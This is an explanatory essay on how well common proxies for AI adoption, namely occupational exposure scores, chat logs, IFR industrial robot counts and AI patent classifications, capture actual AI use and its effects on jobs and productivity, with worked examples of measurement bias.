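# Do the Proxies Economists Use for AI Adoption Measure What Studies Claim?

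## What a proxy for AI adoption is and how it can mislead

Economists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs, wages and productivity need to know how much people use it, but they can rarely observe this. In the United States, neither the Current Population Survey, the main household survey of the labour force, nor the government's annual survey of employment and pay by occupation includes questions about AI. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's inventory of the data for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, describes what researchers do instead. They score each occupation by how much AI could help with its work, then look at what happened to employment in the high-scoring occupations.

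Such a score is a proxy, a quantity that researchers can observe and use in place of one they cannot. Other proxies for AI adoption include counts of industrial robots, AI patents, job advertisements that name AI skills, surveys, and chat logs (records of conversations with an AI product). A study can be otherwise sound and still go wrong because its proxy measures something other than what its conclusion is about.

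### From what AI can do to what it changes

Studies often conflate five things. Capability is what AI systems can do. Exposure is how much of a job's work AI could help with or do, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is whether a worker or firm uses AI at all, and intensity is how much adopters use it, for example in hours or spending. Effect is what changes as a result of that use, such as employment or output.

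A language model can summarise contracts, so a paralegal's job has some exposure to AI if that task fills a quarter of the week. The law firm may still forbid the software because its clients' documents are confidential, or it may buy licences for software that the paralegal uses only twice a month. Even if the paralegal uses it heavily, the effect on employment is uncertain, since the firm might hire fewer paralegals, or might cut its fees and win enough new work to hire more.

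Each step in this chain can happen without the next. *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), objects that exposure measures rate only whether automating a task is feasible. They leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. The review also concludes that nobody yet knows whether exposure is good or bad for the worker.

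*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) divides the chain differently, into four layers: capability, availability (a usable product exists), observed use, and delegated use, where someone has written a task into standing instructions for an AI system. It treats each layer as roughly nested inside the one before, though the nesting is loose in practice. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) builds an exposure index that counts a task only if AI could halve the time it takes, and compares it with usage records for Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. One version of the index rated 304 of 1,288 tasks with recorded use as "not exposed". Most of those 304 tasks include some drafting or paperwork, and people can use AI for that part without halving the time the whole task takes.

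| Proxy | What researchers count | Nearest link on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | Inventions, sometimes matched to job tasks by their wording | Capability |
| Exposure scores | Tasks that AI could do or speed up | Exposure |
| Job advertisements | Vacancies that name AI skills | Adoption, by firms that hire for it |
| Firm and worker surveys | Respondents who report using AI | Adoption, sometimes intensity |
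| Chat logs | Conversations with one company's product, sorted into tasks | Intensity, among that product's users |
| Industrial robots | Machines in operation per 10,000 employees | Adoption and intensity, but of robots |

No proxy in the table measures the last link. Researchers estimate effects by pairing a proxy with an outcome, and the further the proxy is from measuring actual use, the more they have to assume. A high exposure score can support the claim that AI could speed up much of a job, but more evidence is needed to claim that AI reduced hiring in that job. Measures of the same link can also disagree. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent.

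### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Exposure scores and most chat-log measures use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks because a technology may transform one task and leave the rest unchanged. They score each task, then average the scores for each occupation.

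Here is a small invented case. An insurance clerk spends half the week talking to claimants, 30 percent of it drafting letters and 20 percent looking up old claims in the company's own system. Under the Eloundou rubric, a widely used 2023 rule, a task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with added software, could halve the time it takes. Talking to claimants scores 0 and drafting scores 1. Looking up claims would need extra software, and researchers commonly give such tasks half credit, 0.5. The clerk's exposure score is then

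0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40.

A simple average of the three task scores would give 0.50. The weighted score falls to 0.30 if the task that needs extra software gets no credit, and rises to 0.50 if it gets full credit. All these figures describe the same clerk and the same AI. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give for unbuilt software. That seems right, because the answer depends on whether the user wants the score to describe this year or a later one.

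Researchers also choose how to weight tasks. Mouchel and colleagues estimate time shares from workers' answers about how relevant and how frequent each task is, whereas Lee and colleagues weight tasks by their rated importance. Importance can differ from time spent, since a surgeon's most important task may fill a small part of the week. The ratings also go out of date. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists new task ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release, so most occupations in that release have older ones.

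### Comparing changes in more and less exposed jobs

Once each occupation has a score, studies usually compute a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. Suppose that in 2022 juniors made up 40 percent of new hires among financial analysts, a job with a high exposure score, and 30 percent among carpenters, a job with a low one. By 2025 the shares are 33 and 28 percent. The share has fallen by 7 points among analysts and 2 points among carpenters, so the estimate is the difference between those changes, a fall of 5 points.

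The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the two jobs, and also anything that hit both equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. With hundreds of occupations, researchers run the same comparison as a regression:

Y = occupation effect + year effect + β × (P × Post) + error

Y is the outcome, P is the occupation's score on the proxy, and Post equals 1 in the years after the technology arrives and 0 before. The coefficient β is the extra change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit higher score. If the analysts score 0.6 and the carpenters 0.1, and hiring falls 5 points more for the analysts, then β = −5 / 0.5 = −10.

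All of this assumes that without AI, the junior share would have moved in parallel in the two jobs. Researchers can check whether the shares moved in parallel before 2022, but not whether they would have continued to do so without AI. If another shock hit analysts harder than carpenters at about the same time, β would include its effect too.

### Three tests of a proxy

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out checks for measures of things that nobody can observe directly. Three of these checks matter most for AI proxies.

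One test of a proxy is whether it matches the definition of what it stands for. An exposure score may measure exposure well and still be the wrong measure of adoption. The test needs a fixed definition, because no single measure can capture a term that people understand in several ways.

A proxy can be checked against other proxies for the same thing, but two proxies that rank occupations similarly can still give some of them very different scores. The usage-adjusted index of Mouchel and colleagues has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores from the Eloundou rubric. Yet court reporters drop from 0.96 on the 2023 scores to 0.21 on the newer index, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. Two measures may also agree because they share data or methods, and these two use O\*NET's task list and the same halving rule.

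Across 756 occupations, the 2023 exposure scores have a correlation of 0.64 with observed Claude use. Part of that agreement is built in, because Anthropic's usage measure counts a task only if its 2023 score is at least 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at tasks above that threshold. They calculated how often a task with recorded use had a higher score than a task without. The result was 0.543, compared with 0.766 across all tasks and 0.5 expected by chance. The scores therefore separate broad classes of task, but among tasks with high scores, they barely predict which ones people use AI for.

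*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the US research organisation Equitable Growth, calls exposure scores a "useful but imperfect proxy" and adds that nobody can yet compare them with evidence. The second point is too strong, given comparisons like this one. Recorded use shows that people found AI of some help with a task, though a lack of recorded use may mean only that they have not tried it, or that they use another company's product.

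### What error in a proxy does to an estimate

A proxy that fails these tests does not always produce an estimate that is too small. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) derives this result algebraically for proxies built from chat logs, which have their own error, but it applies to proxies in general.

Let E be true exposure and Y the change in some outcome, with Y = βE + error. The researcher has no data on E and uses a proxy instead:

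P = λE + v

Here λ (lambda) is how far the proxy moves when true exposure moves by one unit, and v is noise unrelated to E. A regression of Y on P estimates the covariance of Y and P divided by the variance of P. The covariance is βλVar(E), provided the proxy is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. The variance is λ²Var(E) + Var(v). Write κ (kappa) for Var(E)/Var(v), the amount of real variation relative to noise, and divide top and bottom by Var(v). In a large sample the estimated coefficient tends to

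βλκ / (λ²κ + 1).

Suppose each ten-point rise in true exposure lowers hiring by 2 percent, so that β = −2. If the proxy has the right scale but half its variation is noise, then λ = 1 and κ = 1, and the estimate is −2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = −1, half the true effect. If the proxy moves half as far as true exposure and has little noise, say λ = 0.5 and κ = 12, the estimate is −2 × 0.5 × 12 / (0.25 × 12 + 1) = −12/4 = −3, which overstates the effect by half.

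Noise in a proxy shrinks the estimated effect because it gives different scores to occupations with the same true exposure. Hiring in those occupations doesn't differ along with the scores, so the regression underestimates the effect of exposure on hiring.

A compressed scale has the opposite effect and exaggerates the estimate. Suppose true exposure is 10 percent in one occupation and 50 percent in another, but a cautious scorer rates them 20 and 40. If every ten points of true exposure lowers hiring by 2 percent, hiring falls by 8 percent more in the second occupation. The researcher sees a gap of only 20 points and infers a fall of 4 percent for every ten, twice the true effect. In the worked example, compression alone would have given an estimate of −4, but noise makes up a quarter of the proxy's variation and brings the estimate back to −3. Economists call an error that is related to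 the true quantity non-classical measurement error. If λ is negative, so that the proxy falls as true exposure rises, the estimate has the wrong sign.

Many studies divide the proxy by its standard deviation (a measure of its typical spread) before running the regression, which corrects for scale but not for noise. The estimate then equals the true effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, multiplied by the correlation between the proxy and true exposure. In the second example that correlation is 0.87, so the estimate goes from 50 percent too large to 13 percent too small. The drawback is that one standard deviation may represent different amounts of AI for different proxies.

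### When the proxy also tracks something else

So far the proxy has contained AI exposure and noise. It may also contain a second cause of the outcome, and then even a perfect measure of exposure can mislead. Remote work is the obvious candidate, since the jobs that AI could help with are largely jobs that people can do from home. Let W be remote work and γ (gamma) its effect on the outcome. If AI has no effect at all, a regression on the AI proxy alone still tends to

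γ × Cov(W, P) / Var(P).

Suppose each standard deviation of remote work cuts the junior share of hires by 2 points, AI has no effect, and remote work and the AI proxy, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.77. A study that doesn't control for remote work will report that each standard deviation of AI exposure cuts the junior share by 2 × 0.77 = 1.54 points. A bigger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

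*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' AI exposure and their exposure to remote work. The study used data on 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and first estimated each effect alone. One standard deviation more AI exposure went with a fall of 1.34 points in the junior share. With both exposures in one regression, the AI estimate shrank to 0.41, while the remote-work estimate fell only from 1.69 to 1.42. On these numbers, remote work accounted for more than two thirds of the apparent AI effect.

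Noise matters here too, because when a regression includes two related causes, it tends to attribute part of the effect of the worse-measured one to the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that only an implausibly bad AI measure could have produced their result. However, their simulations assumed classical error, which is purely random, and the error in an exposure score may well not be. Their remote work measure was also closer to adoption than their AI measure. For remote work, they counted job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022, but for AI they had only exposure, because no measure of actual adoption existed at the same scale. They do not claim that AI had no effect on junior hiring, and their evidence could not show that. It does undermine the practice of reading a coefficient on an exposure score as the effect of AI when the regression omits remote work.

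## Counting industrial robots

The standard source for counts of industrial robots is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, whose figures go back to 1993 for some countries. Economists have used these figures to produce influential estimates of the effects of automation. Some researchers also use them as a measure of AI, which is much harder to defend.

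### What the IFR counts as a robot

The IFR counts manipulators, which are mostly mechanical arms. According to its statistical yearbook, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the machine must run automatically from a program and move along at least three axes, and users must be able to reprogram its motions and adapt it to other kinds of work. An arm that welds car doors but could be adapted to load a press qualifies. Lifts, conveyors, knitting machines and automated warehouse systems don't. If a firm mounts an arm on a self-driving cart, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart as a service robot, which it covers in separate statistics.

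The count excludes standalone software, such as a machine-learning system that a bank uses for fraud checks or a chatbot that a law firm's staff use to draft letters. It also misses much of the investment inside factories. The IFR estimates that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of a working installation, according to *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022), an examination of the IFR database. Computers, software and other equipment make up the rest.

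The IFR's figures come from robot suppliers rather than users. Nearly all suppliers report their yearly installations by country, application (such as welding or painting) and customer industry, and national robotics associations fill some of the gaps. Suppliers may report shipments instead of installations, so a robot that a reseller exports can be counted in the wrong country. The figures leave out robots that a manufacturer builds for its own plants. The IFR collects the data mainly to inform its members about their market, and Jurkat and colleagues warn that academic use has always been of secondary importance to it.

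### Unknown industries and assumed lifetimes

Most research on industrial robots requires data on which industry uses them, and those data are often missing. Jurkat and colleagues found that, on average, 45.2 percent of a country's robot stock between 1993 and 2019 was not assigned to a specific industry. That average is high largely because of small markets. In Western and Northern Europe the figure was 27.9 percent, and the overall share has fallen sharply since 2005. Researchers who want industry totals for the 1990s still have to exclude many robots or make assumptions about how to divide them among industries.

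Some zeros in the data are false. To protect suppliers' confidential data, the IFR publishes a figure only if at least four companies contributed. If only three companies sold robots to a country's drug makers, the IFR moves those robots to a broader or "unspecified" category and shows zero for drug makers. This rule affects installations from 2014 onwards, so a researcher could mistake a change in disclosure for a fall in robot purchases.

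The IFR also classifies industries differently from official employment statistics. The IFR puts rubber and glass parts for cars under the car industry, whereas the international classification puts them under rubber and glass. Dividing IFR robot counts by official employment therefore overstates the number of robots per worker in the car industry and understates it in the rubber industry. Jurkat and colleagues published a table to reconcile the two systems, but a perfect match is impossible.

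To get from yearly sales to the number of robots in use, the IFR assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years and then disappears. (Japan's robot association supplies its own figure.) Jurkat and colleagues worked out the yearly rate of loss, δ (delta), that these stock figures imply:

stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + installations this year

A country that starts with 100 robots, installs 15 and ends with 111 has lost 4, so its depreciation rate, δ, is 4 percent. This rate averaged 4 percent across countries and about 7 percent for the world total. Growth economists usually prefer a constant rate, and several studies have recalculated the stocks with rates of 5, 10 or 15 percent. Of 100 robots bought in one year, the IFR still counts all 100 after six years and none after thirteen. A constant 10 percent rate leaves 53 after six years and 25 after thirteen.

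Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that robots last about 15 years on average, but Müller expects the cheap models of recent years to last less than five. The IFR also counts each robot as one unit whatever its size or quality, so if robots have improved, the count understates how fast robot capacity has grown.

### China's robot density and the missing workers

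Comparisons between countries usually rely on robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 employees, typically in manufacturing. The workforce figures come from different sources than the robot counts. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* lists the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat and national statistics offices among them. Errors in the workforce figures can distort robot density more than errors in the robot count, as the figures for China show.

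The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) reported that China had 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023, the third-highest density in the world, compared with 295 in the United States. ITIF, a Washington think tank, had already used an earlier edition of these statistics in policy debate. Its commentary *China Surpassed the United States in Industrial Robot Density in 2021* (2023) presented density as a key indicator of manufacturing automation.

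Then, in April 2026, the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put China at 166 and ranked it 22nd. The only explanation in the release was that the new figure was based on "updated labor market data" from China's National Bureau of Statistics.

*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, had already argued that the density figure probably left out most manufacturing workers. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 per 10,000 employees implies a manufacturing workforce of only about 37 million. That is close to an official figure for "urban non-private units", a category that dates from the planned economy and leaves out private companies. An official census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees across all types of employer, and another 18 million self-employed people.

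The revised figure is for 2024, so it is not a direct correction of the 470, which is for 2023. The IFR says density rose 17 percent in the year to 2024, which puts the revised figure for 2023 at about 142. The old figure was more than three times that. The new workforce figure can be inferred in the same way as the old one, using the 2024 stock of 2,027,000 robots reported in Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025).

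| China | Robots | Manufacturing workforce | Robots per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as the IFR first published it | 1.76 million | about 37 million (implied) | 470 |
| 2023, all employees | 1.76 million | 105 million | 167 |
| 2023, employees and self-employed | 1.76 million | 123 million | 143 |
| 2024, as the IFR revised it | 2.03 million | about 122 million (implied) | 166 |

The blogger estimated 167 for 2023, counting only employees. An update to the post notes that this is close to the IFR's new figure of 166, but the two figures are for different years. The implied workforce of 122 million suggests that the IFR now includes the self-employed.

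On the revised basis, China's robot density never overtook that of the United States, which was 307 in 2024. Yet China installed 54 percent of the world's new robots that year. It is far ahead in number of robots but 22nd in density, so whether it "leads" depends on which measure a writer uses. The revision also made the published figures from before and after it incomparable. Across the press releases, Asia's density appears to fall from 182 to 131 in a year, but it rose by 11 percent on a consistent basis.

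The old Chinese figures overstated increases in robot density, which distorts regression estimates. The robots that China added in 2024 raised its density by about 24 robots per 10,000 workers using the new workforce figure, but would have raised it by more than 70 using the old one. A study of how one more robot per 10,000 workers affects employment would therefore have divided the same change in jobs by an increase in density about three times too large, and understated the effect. Taking logarithms solves this only if the old figure missed a constant share of the workforce, which is unlikely given how much China's private sector has grown.

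### From robot counts to jobs, wages and productivity

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated what robots did to employment and wages in American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so they inferred each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries:

robot exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs at the start × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

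Suppose robots per thousand workers rise by 10 in car making and by 0.5 in everything else. A town with 20 percent of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4. A town with 2 percent has an exposure of 0.69. If the employment rate then falls by half a percentage point more in the first town, dividing 0.5 by the difference in exposure, 1.71, gives an estimated fall of about 0.3 points for each extra robot per thousand workers.

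American industries may have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, such as a slump in sales that forced them to cut costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict American adoption, and based their estimates on the predicted part. This removes causes specific to the United States, but not shocks that hit the same industry on both continents. Comparing areas also gives only relative effects, because an area with robots may sell cheaper goods to the others or take business from them. After adding a model of trade between areas, they concluded that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

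Graetz and Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They divided each industry's robot stock by the hours its employees worked, then related the growth of this ratio to the growth of output per hour. Hours appear in both ratios, so a fall in hours would raise both even if robots had no effect. To address such problems, they predicted each industry's robot use from the share of its work in 1980 done by occupations that robots could later replace. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5 percent over the period. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but they reduced the share of low-skilled workers.

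Both studies made claims about robots and measured robots, but their measurements had gaps. Jurkat and colleagues point out that the IFR's figures for the United States before 2011 include Canada and Mexico, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's entire study period falls before that year.

Researchers using the same counts have reached different results elsewhere. *The empirics of technology, employment and occupations* (Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed this literature for the World Bank. Chiacchio and colleagues applied the Acemoglu and Restrepo method to 116 regions in six European countries and found job losses similar in size to the American ones. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that new jobs in services made up for those lost in manufacturing. Since all these researchers used IFR data, differences in country, period or method must explain the disagreement.

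Changing the measure can matter as much. Studies that record only whether a firm has adopted robots usually find that adopters grow. Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised employment by around 10 percent within four years, and French adopters by about 11 percent. But employment fell at firms whose competitors adopted robots, so the adopters' gains came partly from their rivals' losses. A yes-or-no measure of a firm's own adoption can't show those losses, and it treats a factory with one robot the same as one with five hundred.

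Another French study, by Aghion and colleagues, measured automation by the value of a firm's industrial equipment or by its electricity use. It found that employment rose with automation in plants and firms, and also across industries that faced international competition. Montobbio and colleagues call electricity use an "indirect and inaccurate proxy for automation". The criticism is fair, because a firm that expands for any reason will tend to use more power and employ more people.

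The review lists the choice of technology measure among the main reasons studies disagree, along with the level of analysis and differences between firms. It doesn't establish how much each contributes. Studies that use industry robot counts mostly examine whole regions or industries, while those that record adoption mostly examine firms, so the measure and the level of analysis tend to change together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare several measures using the same data and method.

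### Robots as a measure of AI

Another problem arises when a study counts robots but draws conclusions about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Transforming Productivity Growth, Labor Markets, and Income Distribution* (2025), Alotaibi used data on 30 economies from 2000 to 2022. The only technology variables were robot installations and robot density, both from the International Federation of Robotics, but a diagram of the study's reasoning labels them "AI and robotics adoption". Higher robot density was associated with higher productivity and more income inequality, and weakly associated with lower employment. Alotaibi concluded that the productivity result supports the view that "AI and robotics" are general-purpose technologies, which raise output across the whole economy, as electricity did.

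The productivity result can support at most a claim about robots. A country whose banks and software firms used AI heavily would score zero on this measure if it had no factory robots. The density figures are also questionable. The study gives China's density in 2022 as 322, whereas the IFR's 2024 release gives 402 for that year, and both predate the revision of the workforce figures. The paper appeared in the first issue of a little-known journal, so it illustrates the substitution of robot counts for AI adoption but doesn't show how common it is.

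There is a reasonable case for using robots this way, because no other measure of automation covers so many countries for so long, and robots increasingly run on AI. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) credits advances in AI, machine vision and sensing with increasing what robots can do. Under its current five-year plan, China aims to turn its AI research towards robots and other physical uses, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

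The IFR's statistics can't show which robots use AI. Müller's yearbook sorts robots by mechanical structure, application and industry. In 2025 the IFR added classes for arms used in medicine and in services such as bartending, but none for robots that use AI. An arm that repeats one programmed weld and an arm that uses a vision model to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin each count as one robot.

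The length of the series also weakens the case for using robots as a proxy for AI. The robot stock in any year reflects 12 years of purchases. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation, so even if every new robot that year had run on AI, they would have made up only about 12 percent of the stock. The series starts in 1993, so it includes many years in which robots had little or nothing to do with AI as people now use the term. A researcher could keep only the recent years, when robots and AI overlap most, but would lose most of the series.

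For robots to be a good proxy for AI, they should at least be most common in the industries where AI matters most. Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, included both robot density and an AI exposure score in a regression using data on 18 industries in 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019. The score averages zero across industries. Manufacturing, where most industrial robots are, scored −0.31, while finance scored 0.58 and communication 0.65. Exposure is not the same as adoption, but these scores suggest that robot counts largely miss the industries where AI is most likely to be used.

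The two measures also behaved differently in the regression. In an industry with average AI exposure, a 1 percent rise in robot density was associated with a fall of about 0.21 percent in employment. AI exposure had no clear effect of its own once Mammadov controlled for fixed differences between industries, but the fall in employment associated with robots was smaller in industries more exposed to AI. For the same rise in robot density, the combined coefficients imply a fall of about 0.29 percent in manufacturing and 0.04 percent in communication.

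Neither estimate is strong evidence about the effects of the technology. Mammadov's AI score for each industry is fixed for all 25 years, so it can't measure the spread of AI. The robot estimate is flawed because employment is the denominator of robot density. If a factory with 10 robots and 1,000 workers loses a contract and lays off 100 people, its density rises from 10 to 11.1 robots per thousand workers, even though it has bought no robots. Some of the negative link between density and employment is therefore arithmetic. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoided this by dividing robots by employment at the start of their period, so later layoffs could not change the measure.

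## Counting AI patents

AI patents cover software as well as machines, so they avoid the main problem with using robot counts to measure AI. Some economists treat these patents as a sign of who has AI, and relate the number that a firm, region or country holds to productivity or jobs. Others treat them as a sign of what AI can do, and score each occupation by how closely the wording of the patents matches descriptions of its tasks. Both groups must first decide which patents are about AI.

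### What makes a patent an AI patent

No single patent category covers AI. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of finding AI patents among all the patents the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted from 1990 to 2019. One comes from the USPTO itself and another from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

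| Method | What makes it an AI patent | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The text contains a term such as "neural network" or "machine learning" | 54,145 |
| WIPO | The patent has certain keywords, certain patent-office classes, or both | 158,652 |
| Science citations | The patent cites at least one academic paper on AI | 178,004 |
| USPTO | A machine-learning model judges that the text describes AI | 595,047 |

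Together, the four methods identified about 732,000 patents as AI patents, but all four agreed on only 10,062, or 1.37 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. The keyword set is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded about 7.4 percent even if the other three methods had found every patent in it. Still, fewer than one in five keyword patents appeared in all three other sets.

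The methods give different results partly because they reflect different ideas of AI. Most of the patents found by keyword contain one of just four terms, including "robot". Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is among the top ten AI patenters by keywords but not by any other method. The citation method finds far more patents from drug companies and universities. The USPTO's model also includes many inventions that merely apply AI, and it classified 16.6 percent of all US patents in 2019 as AI.

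The counting method affects whether AI invention appears to have sped up, as well as the total number of patents. Growth in yearly AI patents rose from 39 percent over the 2000s to 377 percent over the 2010s when patents were identified by keywords, but fell from 132 to 91 percent when they were identified by science citations. Under all four methods, however, IBM, Microsoft and Google were among the top five patenters, and patenting did not become steadily more concentrated in a few firms.

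Keyword lists can also be very broad. The WIPO search terms reproduced in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) include "data mining", "decision tree" and "logistic regression", a standard statistical technique that banks used for credit scoring long before the current interest in AI. The count also depends on which parts of a patent researchers search. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) also followed WIPO's guidance but searched only patent titles for key phrases. It found 132,000 AI patents from 1976 to 2019, fewer than Hötte and colleagues found with WIPO's method over a shorter period.

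### How accurate the classifiers are

Researchers had downloaded the USPTO's AI patent dataset more than 5,000 times by May 2024, so its errors can affect many studies. The office trained a model on patents that were very likely to be about AI and patents that very likely weren't. The model gives every patent document a probability for each of eight branches of AI, such as computer vision or speech, and a document normally counts as AI if any of the eight probabilities reaches 50 percent.

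*The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of the dataset that uses a better language model and harder training examples. The old and new classifications differed for 55 percent of the documents that either version labeled as AI. For machine learning alone, the figure was 70 percent, and in about 42 percent of those disagreements, one version assigned a probability of at least 90 percent that the document was about machine learning while the other assigned 10 percent or less.

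Precision is the share of documents labelled AI that are about AI, and recall is the share of all AI documents that the model finds. In a test on 368 documents, the original dataset had a precision of 40.5 percent and a recall of 37.5 percent. At those rates, if it labels 1,000 documents as AI, only 405 are correct. Those 405 are 37.5 percent of all AI documents, so the true total is 405 / 0.375 = 1,080. The count is nearly right even though most of the documents it includes are not about AI. That may be good enough for a national total, but not for a study that needs to know which firms have AI patents.

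When reviewers checked a sample of the disagreements, the new version had a precision of 68 percent and a recall of 79 percent, against 50 and 21 percent for the old one. The new version also labels about 50 percent more documents as AI each year. Pairolero and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off from 50 to about 86 percent to get a more accurate total. Part of any apparent growth between studies could therefore come from differences in the version and cut-off they used.

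Patent examiners who specialised in AI also struggled with this task. In a sample of documents, they found 82 percent of the real AI patents (recall), but only 35 percent of the documents they labelled as AI were AI patents (precision). Many patents describe software that receives data, processes it and sends out a result, and it is hard to say when that becomes AI. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports 97 percent precision and 91 percent recall for a model trained on the USPTO's labelled patents. This is a large improvement, but the model's results still depend on how the people who labelled those patents defined AI.

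### Inventing AI and using it

Even a perfect list of AI patents would show only which firms invent AI, and those may not be the firms that use it. IBM holds between 5 and 9 percent of company-owned AI patents, depending on the counting method. IBM, Microsoft and Google all sell AI to other businesses, and an insurer that buys their software doesn't get a patent by doing so.

An invented example shows how far this could distort an estimate. A software company holds AI patents, and income from selling its AI product raises its output per worker by 4 percent. Half the firms without AI patents buy the product, which raises their output per worker by 10 percent. The other half see no change, so the average gain among firms without AI patents is 5 percent. A study that compares them with the software company would estimate that AI lowers productivity growth by 1 percentage point, even though it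 raised productivity by 10 percent at the firms that bought it. The bias could also go the other way, because firms that are growing for other reasons can afford more research and patent lawyers.

Fang and colleagues used the movement in a firm's share price around the day it received a patent to estimate how much investors think the patent is worth to the firm. By this measure, AI patents were worth significantly more than other patents in both the United States and China. This is good evidence that inventing AI is profitable, but it doesn't distinguish between profits from selling AI and savings from using it, and it leaves out any gain to customers and any effect on jobs.

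Research on patents and employment has often covered automation in general rather than AI. According to *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024), Mann and colleagues analysed the text of US patents from 1976 to 2014 and found that automation was associated with job losses in manufacturing but job gains in services. Their results can't isolate the effect of AI, because automation patents include a great deal of machinery and ordinary software.

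### Matching patents to job tasks

Text matching depends only on what an invention does, so researchers don't need to know who uses it. Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford University, developed the best-known version in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020).

Webb first selected AI patents by keyword, then used software to extract verbs and their objects from the titles. A title such as "Method for detecting pneumonia" gives the pair (detect, pneumonia). Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports that 16,400 patents yielded 8,000 such pairs. Webb grouped related nouns under broader headings, so that pneumonia and influenza might both become "illness", and calculated how often each pair occurred as a share of all pairs. He then extracted pairs from O\*NET's task descriptions in the same way and gave each one its frequency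 in the patents. An occupation's score is the average frequency of its pairs, with more weight on tasks that are more important, frequent and relevant to the job:

score = sum of (task weight × total frequency of the task's pairs) / sum of (task weight × number of pairs in the task)

Take an invented laboratory technician with three tasks.

| Task | Weight | Pairs | Frequency per 1,000 patent pairs |
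|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse samples to detect illness | 0.5 | (analyse, sample), (detect, illness) | 1 and 3 |
| Record results | 0.3 | (record, result) | 1 |
| Clean equipment | 0.2 | (clean, equipment) | 0 |

The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.3. The bottom is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.5. The technician's score is 2.3 / 1.5, or about 1.5 per 1,000.

The technician's score means little until researchers compare it with the scores of other occupations. It also depends on shares, so it would stay the same if inventors filed ten times as many AI patents of every kind. It measures which kinds of work AI inventors concentrate on, not how much AI can do in total or how well the inventions work.

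People choose the keywords, decide how broadly to group nouns and weight the tasks, so Brookings's description of the method as precise and objective fits only the arithmetic. Word matching also leads to mistakes that a reader wouldn't make. Septiandri and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a data bank from a bank that lends money. Other ways of scoring exposure can give quite different rankings. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and an index based on AI benchmarks.

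### A newer index and its odd results

Septiandri and colleagues tried to fix the matching problem with a language model that compares whole passages instead of word pairs. They used the abstracts as well as the titles of 24,758 AI patents from 2015 to 2022. For each O\*NET task, they found the most similar patent and counted the task as affected if the similarity was above the 90th percentile. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks counted as affected. Cardiovascular technologists had the highest score, 0.64, with 16 of 25 tasks affected.

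If the percentile cut-off is set across all tasks, about a tenth of them will count as affected whether AI can do very little or almost everything. The index can therefore rank occupations, but it can't show whether AI can do more tasks overall than before.

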